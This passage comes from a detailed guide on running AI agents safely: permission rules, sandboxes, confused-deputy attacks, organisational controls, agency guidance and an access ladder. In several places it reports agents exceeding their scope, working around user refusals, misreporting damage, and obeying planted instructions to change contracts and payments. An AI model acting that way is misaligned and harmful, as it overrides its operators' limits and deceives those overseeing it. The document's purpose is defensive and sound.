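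The interpreter rules look more like a misunderstanding. Someone who realised that the Python rule permits nearly everything would have little reason to keep answering prompts for other commands. Yet far more people had an interpreter rule than had simply allowed every command. A developer could reasonably keep the remaining prompts because they still catch some accidents, but settings files can't show how many people had that reason. Finding out would require asking users what they think their rules allow.

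The right remedy depends on why someone runs an agent unsafely. An explanation may be enough if they misread a rule, but if they knowingly chose speed over safety, they will change only if the safer arrangement interrupts them less.

The harness also determines how much a careless click permits. In Claude Code, 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how OpenCode limits what such a click allows. OpenCode looks up the command in a dictionary of about 130 entries to decide how many of the command's words to keep in the new rule. A user who clicks "always allow" on a Git commit therefore permits further commits but not every Git command. This method protects less well against misuse of project scripts, because the agent may be able to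 rewrite a script that the user has just allowed. OpenCode is also permissive overall, since it has no sandbox and allows most actions inside the project by default.

### What users understand about their agents

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of the 115 software practitioners said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, and only 0.9% said they didn't understand it at all. But in the 18 interviews, where people had to explain themselves in their own words, almost half described partial or no understanding. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Salerno and colleagues caution that people tend to overrate their own understanding. The survey also used fixed answers and a different group of people, so the gap between the two results is suggestive at most.

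In the same survey, 62.6% of respondents doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. People who understand agents well can have this doubt too, and it is sensible given how often agents misreport damage.

Practitioners mostly learn what an agent has done from the changes and records it leaves. In total, 73.9% review its changes by hand and 67.0% check its logs or written reasoning, but only 26.2% watch which files it reads. Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is a good way to find damaged files but often misses leaks, because reading a file changes nothing that a reviewer would notice.

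Practitioners may also be giving agents access to data they say they would never share. A majority would never give an agent sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email and other personal information. But without a sandbox, an agent that runs shell commands can already open any such file on its user's account. The published results don't show how many respondents had given an agent this access. The first test in the table would show respondents whether their own agent has it.

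One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Both were experienced developers, but neither had an enforced limit on what the agent could do. The first also lacked a record that would have shown whether the agent respected the refusals. In the survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted persistent logs and 56.1% wanted finer control over what an agent can use.

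How closely people watch an agent also depends on the circumstances. Most respondents (70.1%) pay more attention when the work is important or risky. About a third (31.8%) pay less once an agent has performed reliably, which is risky because the agent's access is as broad as before. Deadlines can also reduce scrutiny. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something described testing and shipping the code without reading any of it. These are self-reports from volunteers, many of whom were recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, and people with strong views on permissions may have been more willing to answer.

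The best evidence on people outside software comes from Wu and colleagues, who recruited 205 participants from the US public. A quarter of the permission questions included data the assistant didn't need, and every question carried a warning about this. Only 3.0% of participants never shared too much, and nobody made the right choice on every item.

Participants' refusals depended heavily on whether they understood the task. They refused to share unnecessary data 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary, but only about 22% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it. Knowing what a task needs therefore helps protect data, although participants still shared data they knew was unnecessary more than a third of the time. The scenarios were imaginary, and people might have been stricter with real data.

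Participants who were more familiar with AI were also more willing to share data. This finding covers only data the tasks needed, so it isn't evidence of carelessness, but it also doesn't support the idea that familiarity makes people more guarded.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) finds that some OpenClaw users describe risk more as the access they give the agent when they install it than as the damage it might do in a particular run, which is a useful way to think about it. One user had put the agent on a rented server so that it couldn't open their files. Another described its configuration as "a set of instructions your agent follows with full permissions". That is close to the truth on a default installation, and it is a good reason to change the default permissions.

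### How oversight changes with experience

In Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of Claude Code, new users let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's text, attributes this to a shift in strategy. Beginners approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

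This is plausible, and it fits the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent as it works, but it doesn't show that experienced users are safer. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Most of this is supervising quality. An interruption can also come too late, and even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

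The comparison has another weakness, because only people who liked the product enough to keep using it reach 750 sessions. Some may have wanted fewer prompts from the start and only found the setting later.

If experience does move people from approving actions to stepping in afterwards, they have to rely more on the limits they set beforehand. Only 50.5% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they constrain an agent before it starts.

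Training might raise that share, but none of these studies tested it. A useful trial would have half of a group of new operators practise the seven tests. A month later, researchers would inspect the whole group's settings for rules like the Python one and ask each person to restore a file. A certificate based on multiple-choice questions would probably be weaker evidence of skill, because a person can define least privilege correctly and still have a rule that allows any command.

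### Expertise or safe defaults

People who know OpenClaw well disagree about who should run it. Chua argues that it takes the skills of someone who manages servers. The operator has to keep a background service running, configure keys, connect chat channels and vet add-ons, but the one-line installation command hides this work. Chua thinks people who can follow the installation steps often can't see the security implications of what they have set up. An OpenClaw maintainer who goes by Shadow warned that if you can't use a command line, it is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network*. Rudolph writes that version 2.0 now picks up subscriptions and keys already on the computer and lets newcomers finish the set-up by talking to the agent.

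The opposing view is that safety should depend on safe defaults rather than the user's skill, as it does on phones and in browsers. Few people who install phone apps could configure a sandbox, and nobody expects them to.

The number of exposed installations supports Chua less than it first seems to. *ASTELD* (2026) cites live checks from late March that found roughly 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, more than 15,000 of them open to known attacks that let a stranger run code. These counts are second-hand and don't show how many installations anyone broke into. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to Docker mistakes, cloud servers and deliberate choices. An ordinary installation isn't reachable from outside, so many operators must have opened theirs up themselves.

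Default settings are also partly to blame. OpenClaw lists its container images as an exception that accepts outside connections by default, and tells operators to require a login as well. Someone who put the agent in a container to protect their files could therefore start with a riskier network setting than someone who took no precautions. OpenClaw's documentation now describes a Gateway that refuses connections from other computers unless a login is working, which is better because it also protects people who don't know about the setting.

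A bigger problem for Chua's side is that technical skill doesn't reliably produce safe behaviour. The people with interpreter rules in Claude Code were command-line users, so they would all have passed Shadow's test. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have specialists on staff, yet both misjudged what their own test agents could reach. Skill also offers little protection against some attacks. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit by getting the user to click one malicious link. Updating the software promptly protects a beginner from such a flaw as well as it protects an expert.

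The comparison with phones partly supports relying on defaults. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which Android users paid little attention to permission requests and understood them poorly. If phones are tolerably safe anyway, that is probably due much more to the system that isolates apps from each other than to the prompts.

But safe defaults are harder to set for an agent than for a phone app. Wu and colleagues point out that a developer can mostly name in advance the few resources an app will use, whereas an agent's needs emerge during the task. A personal assistant is useful largely because it carries information from one app to another, which a phone's defaults prevent. No single default would cover the range of things that go wrong, either. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 342 Reddit posts and GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security and found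 521 weaknesses of 59 kinds.

People also abandon defaults that get in their way. Claude Code used to ask before most commands by default, and users responded by setting broad permission rules and bypassing checks. A safe default has to let ordinary work continue, because it won't protect people who change it.

Chua is right about OpenClaw as it ships. Sandboxing is off by default, so it doesn't protect an operator who doesn't know to turn it on. Fortune reports that Shea-Blymyer similarly thinks most average users are unlikely to fully understand the security issues, despite the project's documentation. The argument for expertise is weaker for agents in general, because OpenClaw's users need that expertise to make up for a gap in one product. A maker can build in the sandbox, reject rules that effectively give the agent full control, and provide a stop button that works.

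An agent's maker can't supply knowledge of the operator's own affairs. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) notes that privacy in a self-hosted agent depends largely on choices such as which data sources it can access. A maker setting defaults can't know that a client's contract forbids sharing a document, or that cancelling a booking would make a stranger lose her place. The translator can judge both without using a command line.

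### What three kinds of user can run

**A person with no technical background**, such as the translator, can learn to list an agent's accounts, spot text that strangers wrote, judge what she can undo and restore a file. She usually can't configure a sandbox or tell whether it has failed. She can reasonably run a packaged agent that is isolated from the start, such as Claude Cowork, which runs in a virtual machine, if it works on copied folders or a second mailbox and she sends the drafts it writes. She gives up less by doing this than she once would have, since TechSpot estimates that agents inside apps people already pay for do about 80% of what OpenClaw does.

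She should not run OpenClaw on her main computer, even though version 2.0 would let her install it in an afternoon. Chua mentions on-site installation services in China, but paying for setup solves only part of the problem, because an installer who leaves after an hour won't be there for the next update and may have seen her passwords. If she wants OpenClaw, she needs someone she trusts to maintain it.

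**A developer** can reasonably run a coding agent on a backed-up project, in a sandbox that contains only that project, with an automated reviewer and no credentials for live systems. They can also run OpenClaw in a virtual machine or on a spare computer, with accounts created for it. The job title alone shouldn't be taken as proof of skill, so the developer should first check the settings file for interpreter rules and try the decoy file. A developer who fails either test should use only the packaged products until they have fixed the problem. One who passes both should still keep the agent away from their main mailbox and customers' data.

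**A security-trained administrator** can run a self-hosted agent unattended, because they can route its traffic through a proxy, keep its logs on another machine and check that both still work after an update. They can also use features that would be of little benefit to most people. For example, OpenClaw's cloud workers do a session's coding on a throwaway machine that holds no permanent keys, only credentials that expire after ten minutes.

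Training an administrator doesn't make the model better at resisting a malicious email, so the administrator still has to add further safeguards before giving one agent private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. The administrator also needs time to maintain and monitor the agent. A well-designed set-up that nobody has updated for months may be less safe than a packaged product that updates itself, and an agent that runs overnight needs automatic stops or a second person who can respond to alarms.

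## What organisations can do that individuals cannot

An organisation can pay a second person to respond to alarms at night. It can also lock an agent's settings so that the people who use the agent can't loosen them, which an individual running her own agent can't do to herself. But an organisation's agent may take requests from hundreds of people with different access rights, a problem individuals rarely have.

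### Resources for safe operation

| Resource | Individual | Small firm | Large organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings that users can't override | None, because she can undo any setting she makes | Often available in business products, if someone configures them | Administrators set them on every device |
| Managed identities for agents | Separate accounts that she creates by hand | Separate accounts, which staff may end up sharing | A central system issues, limits and revokes each agent's credentials |
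| Monitoring staff | Herself, while she is awake | Someone with another main job | A security team, sometimes around the clock |
| Spare environments | An old laptop or a rented machine | A few rented machines | Test copies of its main systems |
| Incident response | A list of steps on paper | A contractor, often hired after the incident | A rehearsed plan and staff on call |
| Legal advice | Usually none | By the hour | In-house lawyers |
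| Ability to absorb a loss | One lost client can spoil a year | One long outage can threaten the business | Most single incidents are affordable |

Locked settings are probably the most valuable protection an organisation can add, because many skilled users write rules that allow almost any command. An administrator can forbid such rules for everyone at once, or permit only the sandboxed modes, as OpenAI does in its managed settings for Codex. This takes one careful administrator instead of several hundred careful users. A mistake in the central settings also affects every user, so those settings deserve more testing than the settings on one person's laptop.

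An organisation's ability to absorb a loss is limited reassurance, because the harm can also fall on other people. A large company can pay for a leak of customer records, but it can't restore the customers' privacy.

Small firms may well be in the weakest position. They hold other people's data and have several people using each agent, but they often employ nobody whose main job is security. When PocketOS's agent deleted the live database, the company had to wait for its cloud provider to recover the data.

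### Singapore's three contexts

IMDA distinguishes between personal or developer experiments, internal company use, and customer-facing or public use. It wants stronger safeguards where the risk is higher but doesn't give a separate checklist for each context, so readers have to infer some of the safeguards each one adds.

In a personal experiment, most of the harm falls on the person who chose to take the risk. For this case, IMDA mainly advises keeping the agent away from payments and sensitive data.

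With **internal use**, colleagues can also instruct the agent, and it can damage shared systems. IMDA advises companies to keep the open-source version of OpenClaw out of core production systems and systems that hold sensitive data. Those systems need products with built-in identity management, enforced policies and data controls. IMDA also recommends "Zero Trust" principles, under which a company assumes an attacker is already inside, grants only the access each task needs and monitors continuously. Employees need training in what the agent can reach and which actions require approval. A person should approve any message the agent sends outside the company on the company's behalf.

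**Public-facing use** lets strangers instruct the agent without having to hide text in an email. It also exposes customers to harm from an agent they didn't choose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The company adds a scheduling tool from another supplier and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the tool, and the agent changes accounts at its request because the system checked permissions only once. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permission for every request and separating the agents would limit the damage.

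An operator can move from one context to another without noticing. If the translator lets clients message her agent for a quote, she is running a public-facing service, even if she still runs the agent on the same laptop.

### Everyone who messages a shared agent uses its authority

Suppose a ten-person firm adds an OpenClaw agent to its Slack channel and gives it the manager's login to the shared drive. The agent can then open the payroll file, which an intern can't. If the intern asks for last month's salaries, the agent may post them.

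OpenClaw states openly that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its operator gave it. IMDA adds that the software has no built-in, fine-grained permissions for individual users, so in a shared channel it may take instructions from any participant. McKerchar, security chief of the security company Sophos, points out in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* that the agent creates a single point of failure even in a company with a segmented network and two-factor authentication.

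OpenClaw therefore supports only one trust boundary per Gateway, which in practice means one operator or a team whose members all trust each other. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can read and search every session on the same Gateway, so the intern might not even need the payroll file and could ask the agent what the manager discussed with it yesterday. Operators can restrict this access and assign roles that limit what each teammate's connection may do, but OpenClaw describes the roles as guardrails for collaboration and not as isolation. For people who don't trust each other, it recommends separate Gateways, preferably on separate machines or at least under separate operating system accounts.

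Most companies need more than trust to decide who can share an agent. A manager may trust an intern completely and still have a legal duty not to show them the payroll. It is safer to give each group of people with the same access rights its own installation, which could mean separate ones for payroll, sales and support. If that is impractical, IMDA suggests restricting who can post in the channel or requiring a person's approval for particular actions.

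OpenClaw's developers write that most failures here are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", rather than exotic attacks. An individual avoids most of these by being the only person who can message the agent, but she loses this protection if she adds the agent to a family group chat.

### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a trusted program that someone with few rights tricks into using its greater rights for them. The intern's request for the payroll is a simple case. The procurement scenario from the six agencies shows how an outsider can do the same through a tool:

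1. A company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, to avoid delays. It reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and stop questioning its actions.
3. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. Nobody protected the tool carefully, because it seemed low-risk.
4. The attacker uses this foothold to send the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments.
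5. No alert goes off, because the agent is allowed to do these things. The logs name the agent, not the attacker.

The theft in this scenario can succeed even if every permission check works correctly. The payment system checks whether the agent may approve a payment, but it should also check who requested the payment. The agencies' patching agent has the same flaw, because it deletes the firewall logs at the request of someone outside the IT group that has the right to delete them.

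The natural remedy is to let an agent do only what both it and the requester are allowed to do. The intern's request would then run with the intern's rights and fail. This is hard to build today because, according to IMDA, standard methods for giving agents such fine-grained, role-based access are still in development. The remedy also fails when the request seems to come from someone with the necessary rights. If the manager asks the agent to read an email that contains planted instructions, the agent acts on them with the manager's rights. An agent that starts work on a schedule has no requester whose rights could limit it. In those cases the company has to narrow the agent's own access or have a person approve the payment.

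Individuals can also face the confused deputy problem, but usually through software rather than colleagues. Krebs on Security quotes a blog post that calls a compromise of the coding agent Cline the supply-chain version of this problem. Developers had authorised Cline to act for them, and the compromised Cline passed that authority to another agent they had never evaluated or agreed to.

### Personal agents at work

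When an employee installs a personal agent on a work laptop, the agent can reach whatever the employee's account can, which may include company email, shared drives and customer records. The agent's mistakes can then harm the company, which didn't choose the agent's settings and may see only the employee's name in its logs. An attacker who takes over the agent also gains access to the company's network. Connecting the agent to a work account from a private phone creates much the same risk.

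In a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers, 31% reported unapproved AI tools in use (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). That figure covers all AI tools, not just agents, and reflects only the use that managers know about. One respondent, a manager at a Canadian healthcare company, admitted to uploading company information to an AI app and said "blocking access doesn't work". This manager already understood the security implications, so a training course would probably have changed little.

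Some employers have banned OpenClaw. CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* forbids staff to install or use it on any company device or in any environment the company manages. In March 2026, Chinese state enterprises and government agencies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing it on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on anonymous sources, reports that some notices banned certain employees from using it even on personal phones connected to the company's network, while others only required prior approval. Several recipients had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal.

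China did not reject agents in general. Tencent and other companies were releasing their own versions, and several local governments offered subsidies to firms that built on OpenClaw. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines and the central bank separately warned about AI in finance. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner issued a statement on the risks to security and personal data, which CUHK's *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks* passed on to the university's computer users. Singapore published advice on how to deploy OpenClaw responsibly. In these examples, the authorities reserved bans for sensitive workplaces and gave everyone else warnings or instructions.

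A company can instead offer employees an agent that it controls. McKerchar thinks OpenClaw should run only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. He thinks most companies with reasonably mature controls can either enforce this or block OpenClaw completely. But he warns that people often ignore a policy that refuses new tools without providing alternatives. He recommends a list of safe tools and, where possible, a structured way for staff to try new ones.

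Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes three companies that chose this route with Claude Code:

- Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave it to all 550 employees, with standard workflows and central records of what the agents do. Its platform engineering manager said that letting everyone build their own workflows without such records "would be very dangerous".
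- Gusto sends traffic to its tool servers through a proxy that inspects prompts and restricts the tools.
- At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers block the most dangerous commands in their settings. The company had considered skipping permission checks too dangerous to allow.

Anthropic published these accounts to promote its own product, and they include no count of incidents. They show that a company can supervise agents centrally, but not that doing so prevents harm. Approving an agent can even increase the damage it could do. Garner connected its agents to its sales, customer support and data systems, giving them more access than many unapproved agents could get.

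None of this evidence compares the two policies directly. A ban is enforceable on company laptops but much less so on an employee's own phone. An employee who still wants an agent may move the work there, where the company can't monitor it. A company that can supervise an agent should therefore ban unmanaged agents and offer its own. A small firm that can't supervise one does better with a ban and a packaged product with few settings, even if some employees break the rule.

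### Whether organisations use their advantage

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reported that 70% of organisations let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, while only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. The figures come from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that the survey covered 10 markets and was published by Illumio, a security company that sells tools for dividing networks into isolated parts.

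The 70% would include a company that lets an agent close routine support tickets, which may be sensible, so the figure doesn't mean that these organisations have given up human approval. The greater worry is organisations that delegate decisions and can't fully audit the results. If 70% delegate and 51% can't fully audit, between 21% and 51% of the sample fall into both groups.

Respondents were much more confident when the question was vague. 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but for many of them that visibility must fall short of a full audit. Also, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

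Lagonsin reports Illumio's finding that 76% had at least one security issue or "warning sign" in the past year. This is less alarming than it sounds because it includes the 35% where AI recommended something that would have created a risk if followed. It is more telling that 26% had an agent or tool connect to systems without security approval and 24% had AI reach data it shouldn't have. Another 24% reported an unauthorised action.

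The survey also suggests that many organisations believe in least privilege but neglect it. Although 69% of respondents said limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, only 25% named explicitly defined permissions as one of their main controls. They could pick only two, so the others may have such permissions as well. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". He has a product to sell, but his explanation is plausible because restricting an agent that already works risks complaints from everyone who uses it.

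Other surveys report similar problems with identities. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) found that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell the activity of agents from that of people. In a separate survey by the same non-profit, only 18% were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents. *SailPoint warns of 40-to-1 gap in AI agent security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that 79% of enterprises run agents in production but 2% have identity tools designed specifically for them. This last comparison is weak evidence of danger, because SailPoint sells such tools and a company can use ordinary identity tools to give each agent its own restricted account.

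The results on monitoring are no better. Rubrik, which also sells security products, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders and found that 23% reported full visibility into the agents in their environment. Illumio's figure was 49%, but its question was about agents' actions rather than the agents themselves. Differences in wording and sample can change the result this much, so neither figure should be treated as the true rate. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs, conducted for the security company Trellix, in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. A team that takes that long can limit a slow leak, but it would respond too late to limit a fast deletion.

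Overreach also seems to be common. Mascellino (2026) reports that 65% of enterprises have seen AI agents act out of scope. This figure is a poor measure of how often it happens, because an enterprise with one incident in a year counts the same as one with a hundred. The share may also be higher among companies that monitor well, since companies without logs notice fewer incidents.

The largest companies may make better use of their resources. In the survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 90% of those at companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion wanted better ways to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 70% at companies with revenue above $5 billion. The difference could reflect better control at larger companies, but respondents were judging their own employers, and a manager in a very large company may know less about what goes wrong. The survey included no companies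 with revenue below $500 million, so it provides no evidence about firms like PocketOS.

Nearly all these surveys rely on people's opinions of their own organisations, and several come from companies that sell solutions to the problems they report. Their numbers are rough, but they are unlikely to all be wrong about the direction. Many organisations have the staff and money to run agents safely but haven't yet used them to do so. A translator whose agent can only add files to one folder may be safer than a company whose agents have broad access that nobody reviews.

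Companies can also fail to assign responsibility for an agent. Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved an agent should answer for what it does, while the security chief decides what it can access and how quickly someone can stop it. If a company names nobody, each department can assume that another one is watching. The translator doesn't have this problem, because she is the only person who could be responsible.

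### What an individual can use instead

The translator can replace some of a company's resources cheaply. A separate device or rented machine gives her a spare environment that she can erase if something goes wrong, without losing her own work. Separate accounts partly replace managed identities, but no central system will remind her to close them, so she should set a calendar reminder.

For an individual, the nearest substitute for locked settings is a hosted agent with limits she cannot change, rather than defaults she can. The provider's engineers then maintain those limits for her.

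She can't easily replace people who watch the agent while she sleeps. Running it only while she is at her desk solves most of that problem, but it rules out overnight work. She also can't absorb losses as a large company can, so she should give the agent only work whose failure she could withstand. She can handle the rest without an agent. For example, a rule in her mail program can move messages from known suppliers into a folder, and no text in an email can make the rule do anything else.

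## Conditions for giving an agent more access

An operator who is happy with an agent will soon want to give it more access, whereas a mail rule needs no more after a year than on its first day. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand published guidance that can be read as two sets of conditions, one for installing any agent and one for expanding its access.

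### The six agencies' conditions

An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it starts using agents. The main points are:

- Strong authentication protects every login, and each role has only the access it needs.
- Credentials expire when the job is complete, and extra rights for part of a task end with that part.
- The agent runs in a sandbox with encryption, limits on the rate of requests and checks on incoming data.
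- The owner fully understands every component and accepts its risks, including anything it might trigger elsewhere.
- The organisation has worked out how an attacker might proceed and regularly tests its plans for responding to incidents.

Most of this is good practice for any software. Nobody can literally meet the condition about components, because nobody fully understands a large language model. A workable version would require the owner to know what each component connects to and what it can trigger. That would still rule out many of the add-ons people install.

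The agencies recommend that organisations start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and increase the agent's access and autonomy in phases. Organisations should use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand the agent's scope and when to withdraw access after failures. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and an agent approved for low-risk tasks must not be able to move into riskier ones by itself. The agencies also recommend rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

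The guidance doesn't specify how many successful runs justify more access or how much access an agent should lose after a failure. It also seems inconsistent about risk. The introduction says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but later pages describe human approval for deleting critical records, which is not a low-risk task. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". That wording treats low-risk work as a starting point rather than a permanent limit, which is the more useful way to read the guidance.

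### Singapore's framework and the missing standards

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) sets no such limit. Under it, an organisation should judge how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, then decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk. Autonomy, complex tasks and exposure to outside content make failure more likely. Sensitive data, broad permissions and actions that are hard to reverse make it more harmful. This approach is more practical than a general ban on risky work, but an organisation that wants to deploy an agent can more easily underestimate the risk.

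One of the framework's case studies shows how such a judgement can go wrong. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, scored every type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act, and takes no part in the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The scheme is sensible, but Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible. If an impostor requests a reset, Dayos can change the password again, but it can't take back what the impostor has read before then. Asking the user for confirmation doesn't prevent this, because the impostor is the one confirming. Operators therefore have to consider whether an action's consequences can be reversed, as well as whether the action itself can.

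GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, offers a better model of phased access. In October 2025 it gave coding agents only to its own staff, only on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. During that phase it built central logging and a route to approved tool servers. The next phase extends the agents to developers in other government agencies and then to contractors. This order is right because GovTech put controls in place before granting the access that required them. However, in its account, IMDA doesn't say which results would have made GovTech stop.

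There is no technical standard for such thresholds yet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its catalogue of security controls for AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the parts for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals in October 2026. (The title uses "super intelligence" because a September executive order requires US agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence".) In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. The security non-profit OWASP publishes a top ten for agentic applications, which both the six agencies and IMDA list as a resource. Lists of attacks and risks help an operator decide what to test, but they don't include criteria for giving an agent more access.

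### A ladder of access

An operator can combine the six agencies' guidance and Singapore's framework into five steps of increasing access, using what is known about how agents fail to fill in the missing thresholds. The operator should apply these steps to each task separately. For example, the translator's agent might file invoices without supervision but only draft her replies to clients.

| Step | Evidence needed to enter | Event that sends the agent back |
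|---|---|---|
| **Read only:** the agent reads chosen files or messages and reports to the operator | The operator has listed everything the agent can reach. Negative tests show that the limits hold and that private data has no way out | The agent reads something outside the list or reaches an unapproved site. Stop it and rebuild its environment |
| **Drafts:** it prepares messages, payments or code changes, and a person sends them | Its reports match the originals in a sample the operator has checked. Its login can't send | A draft includes data the recipient shouldn't see, or follows an instruction planted in an email. Return to read only |
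| **Reversible actions:** it files, labels or reschedules by itself | The operator has undone each kind of action at least once. A clean trial is long enough for the volume of work | The operator can't undo an action, or finds an error too late. Return to drafts |
| **Irreversible actions with approval:** it sends, pays or deletes after a person agrees | A program enforces the approval, even late in a long session. The approver has refused harmful requests planted as a test | An action runs without approval, or the approver accepts a planted request. Return to drafts |
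| **Unattended work:** it takes reversible actions while nobody is watching | The trial included attacks. Automatic stops work, logs are out of the agent's reach, and someone answers alarms in time | The agent gets round a limit or nearly does, or an alarm goes unanswered. Return to supervised work |

An agent allowed to work unattended still needs a person for irreversible actions, so it may prepare a payment overnight but can't make it. An agent can also move from reversible actions to unattended work without ever having permission to pay or delete.

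The first step requires a check on the routes out because even a read-only agent can leak data by loading a web page.

IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject an agent's requests for approval and how quickly they respond. Rejection rates are hard to interpret when most requests are harmless, so the operator should also add a few that look harmful but do nothing if approved.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, helps to define the events after which an agent should lose access. It is voluntary advice, mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. A "control incident" is a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromises a limit the operator set. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have led to one. For example, the translator's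 agent might try to log in with an old password it found, and fail only because she changed the password last month. The three agencies want organisations to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work.

Their definition leaves out actions caused by prompt injection, because the instructions come from an attacker. That exclusion is useful for studying how models behave, but an operator shouldn't apply it when deciding what an agent can access. If an email tricks the agent into sending out a client's file, the agent should lose access to client files even though it was following an attacker's instructions.

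Small mistakes, such as an invoice in the wrong folder, should count towards the failure rate without triggering a demotion each time. Otherwise the operator will soon stop enforcing the rule. IMDA advises setting the criteria for passing and failing before deployment. The criteria for demotion should be set then too, because once the agent has saved the translator an hour a day for a month, she will be tempted to excuse even serious mistakes.

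### How much a clean trial proves

If an agent fails on a fraction *p* of its tasks and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a trial with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, so it solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

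Consider a small firm whose agent handles 50 customer emails on each of 250 working days, or 12,500 a year.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 1,250 |
| 300 | 1% | 125 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12 or 13 |
| 37,500 | 0.008% | 1 |

This firm can complete 300 clean runs in six working days, but that result is compatible with as many as 125 failures a year. The true rate may be far lower, since 1% is only the highest failure rate that the trial leaves reasonably possible. The firm would need three years of clean runs to lower that limit to one failure a year. It would need three years at any volume of work, because running more tasks a year produces evidence faster but also creates more chances to fail.

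Whether 300 runs are enough therefore depends on how much harm a failure would do. The translator's agent files about a dozen invoices a day, or 3,000 a year, so a failure rate of at most 1% means at most 30 misfiled invoices a year, which she could find and move in an afternoon. If each failure sent a client's contract to a stranger, even one a year would be too many, and no trial of a practical size could rule that out, so she would need to give the agent a login that cannot send.

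The calculation also assumes that she notices every failure. If she catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 2%. Agents often report success after doing damage, so she should compare the filed invoices with the originals instead of relying on the agent's reports. The runs also have to resemble the real work, because success on three hundred invoices in one supplier's format is weak evidence that the agent can handle another's.

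Operators can mislead themselves by restarting the count after each failure. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so an operator who keeps restarting will eventually get a clean trial even if the agent hasn't improved. The count should include every run since the last real change to the agent. With one failure in 300 runs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%.

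### Changes and attackers

An agent's failure rate is specific to its combination of model, tools and data. If any of these changes, the earlier runs came from a different system than the one the operator is about to use.

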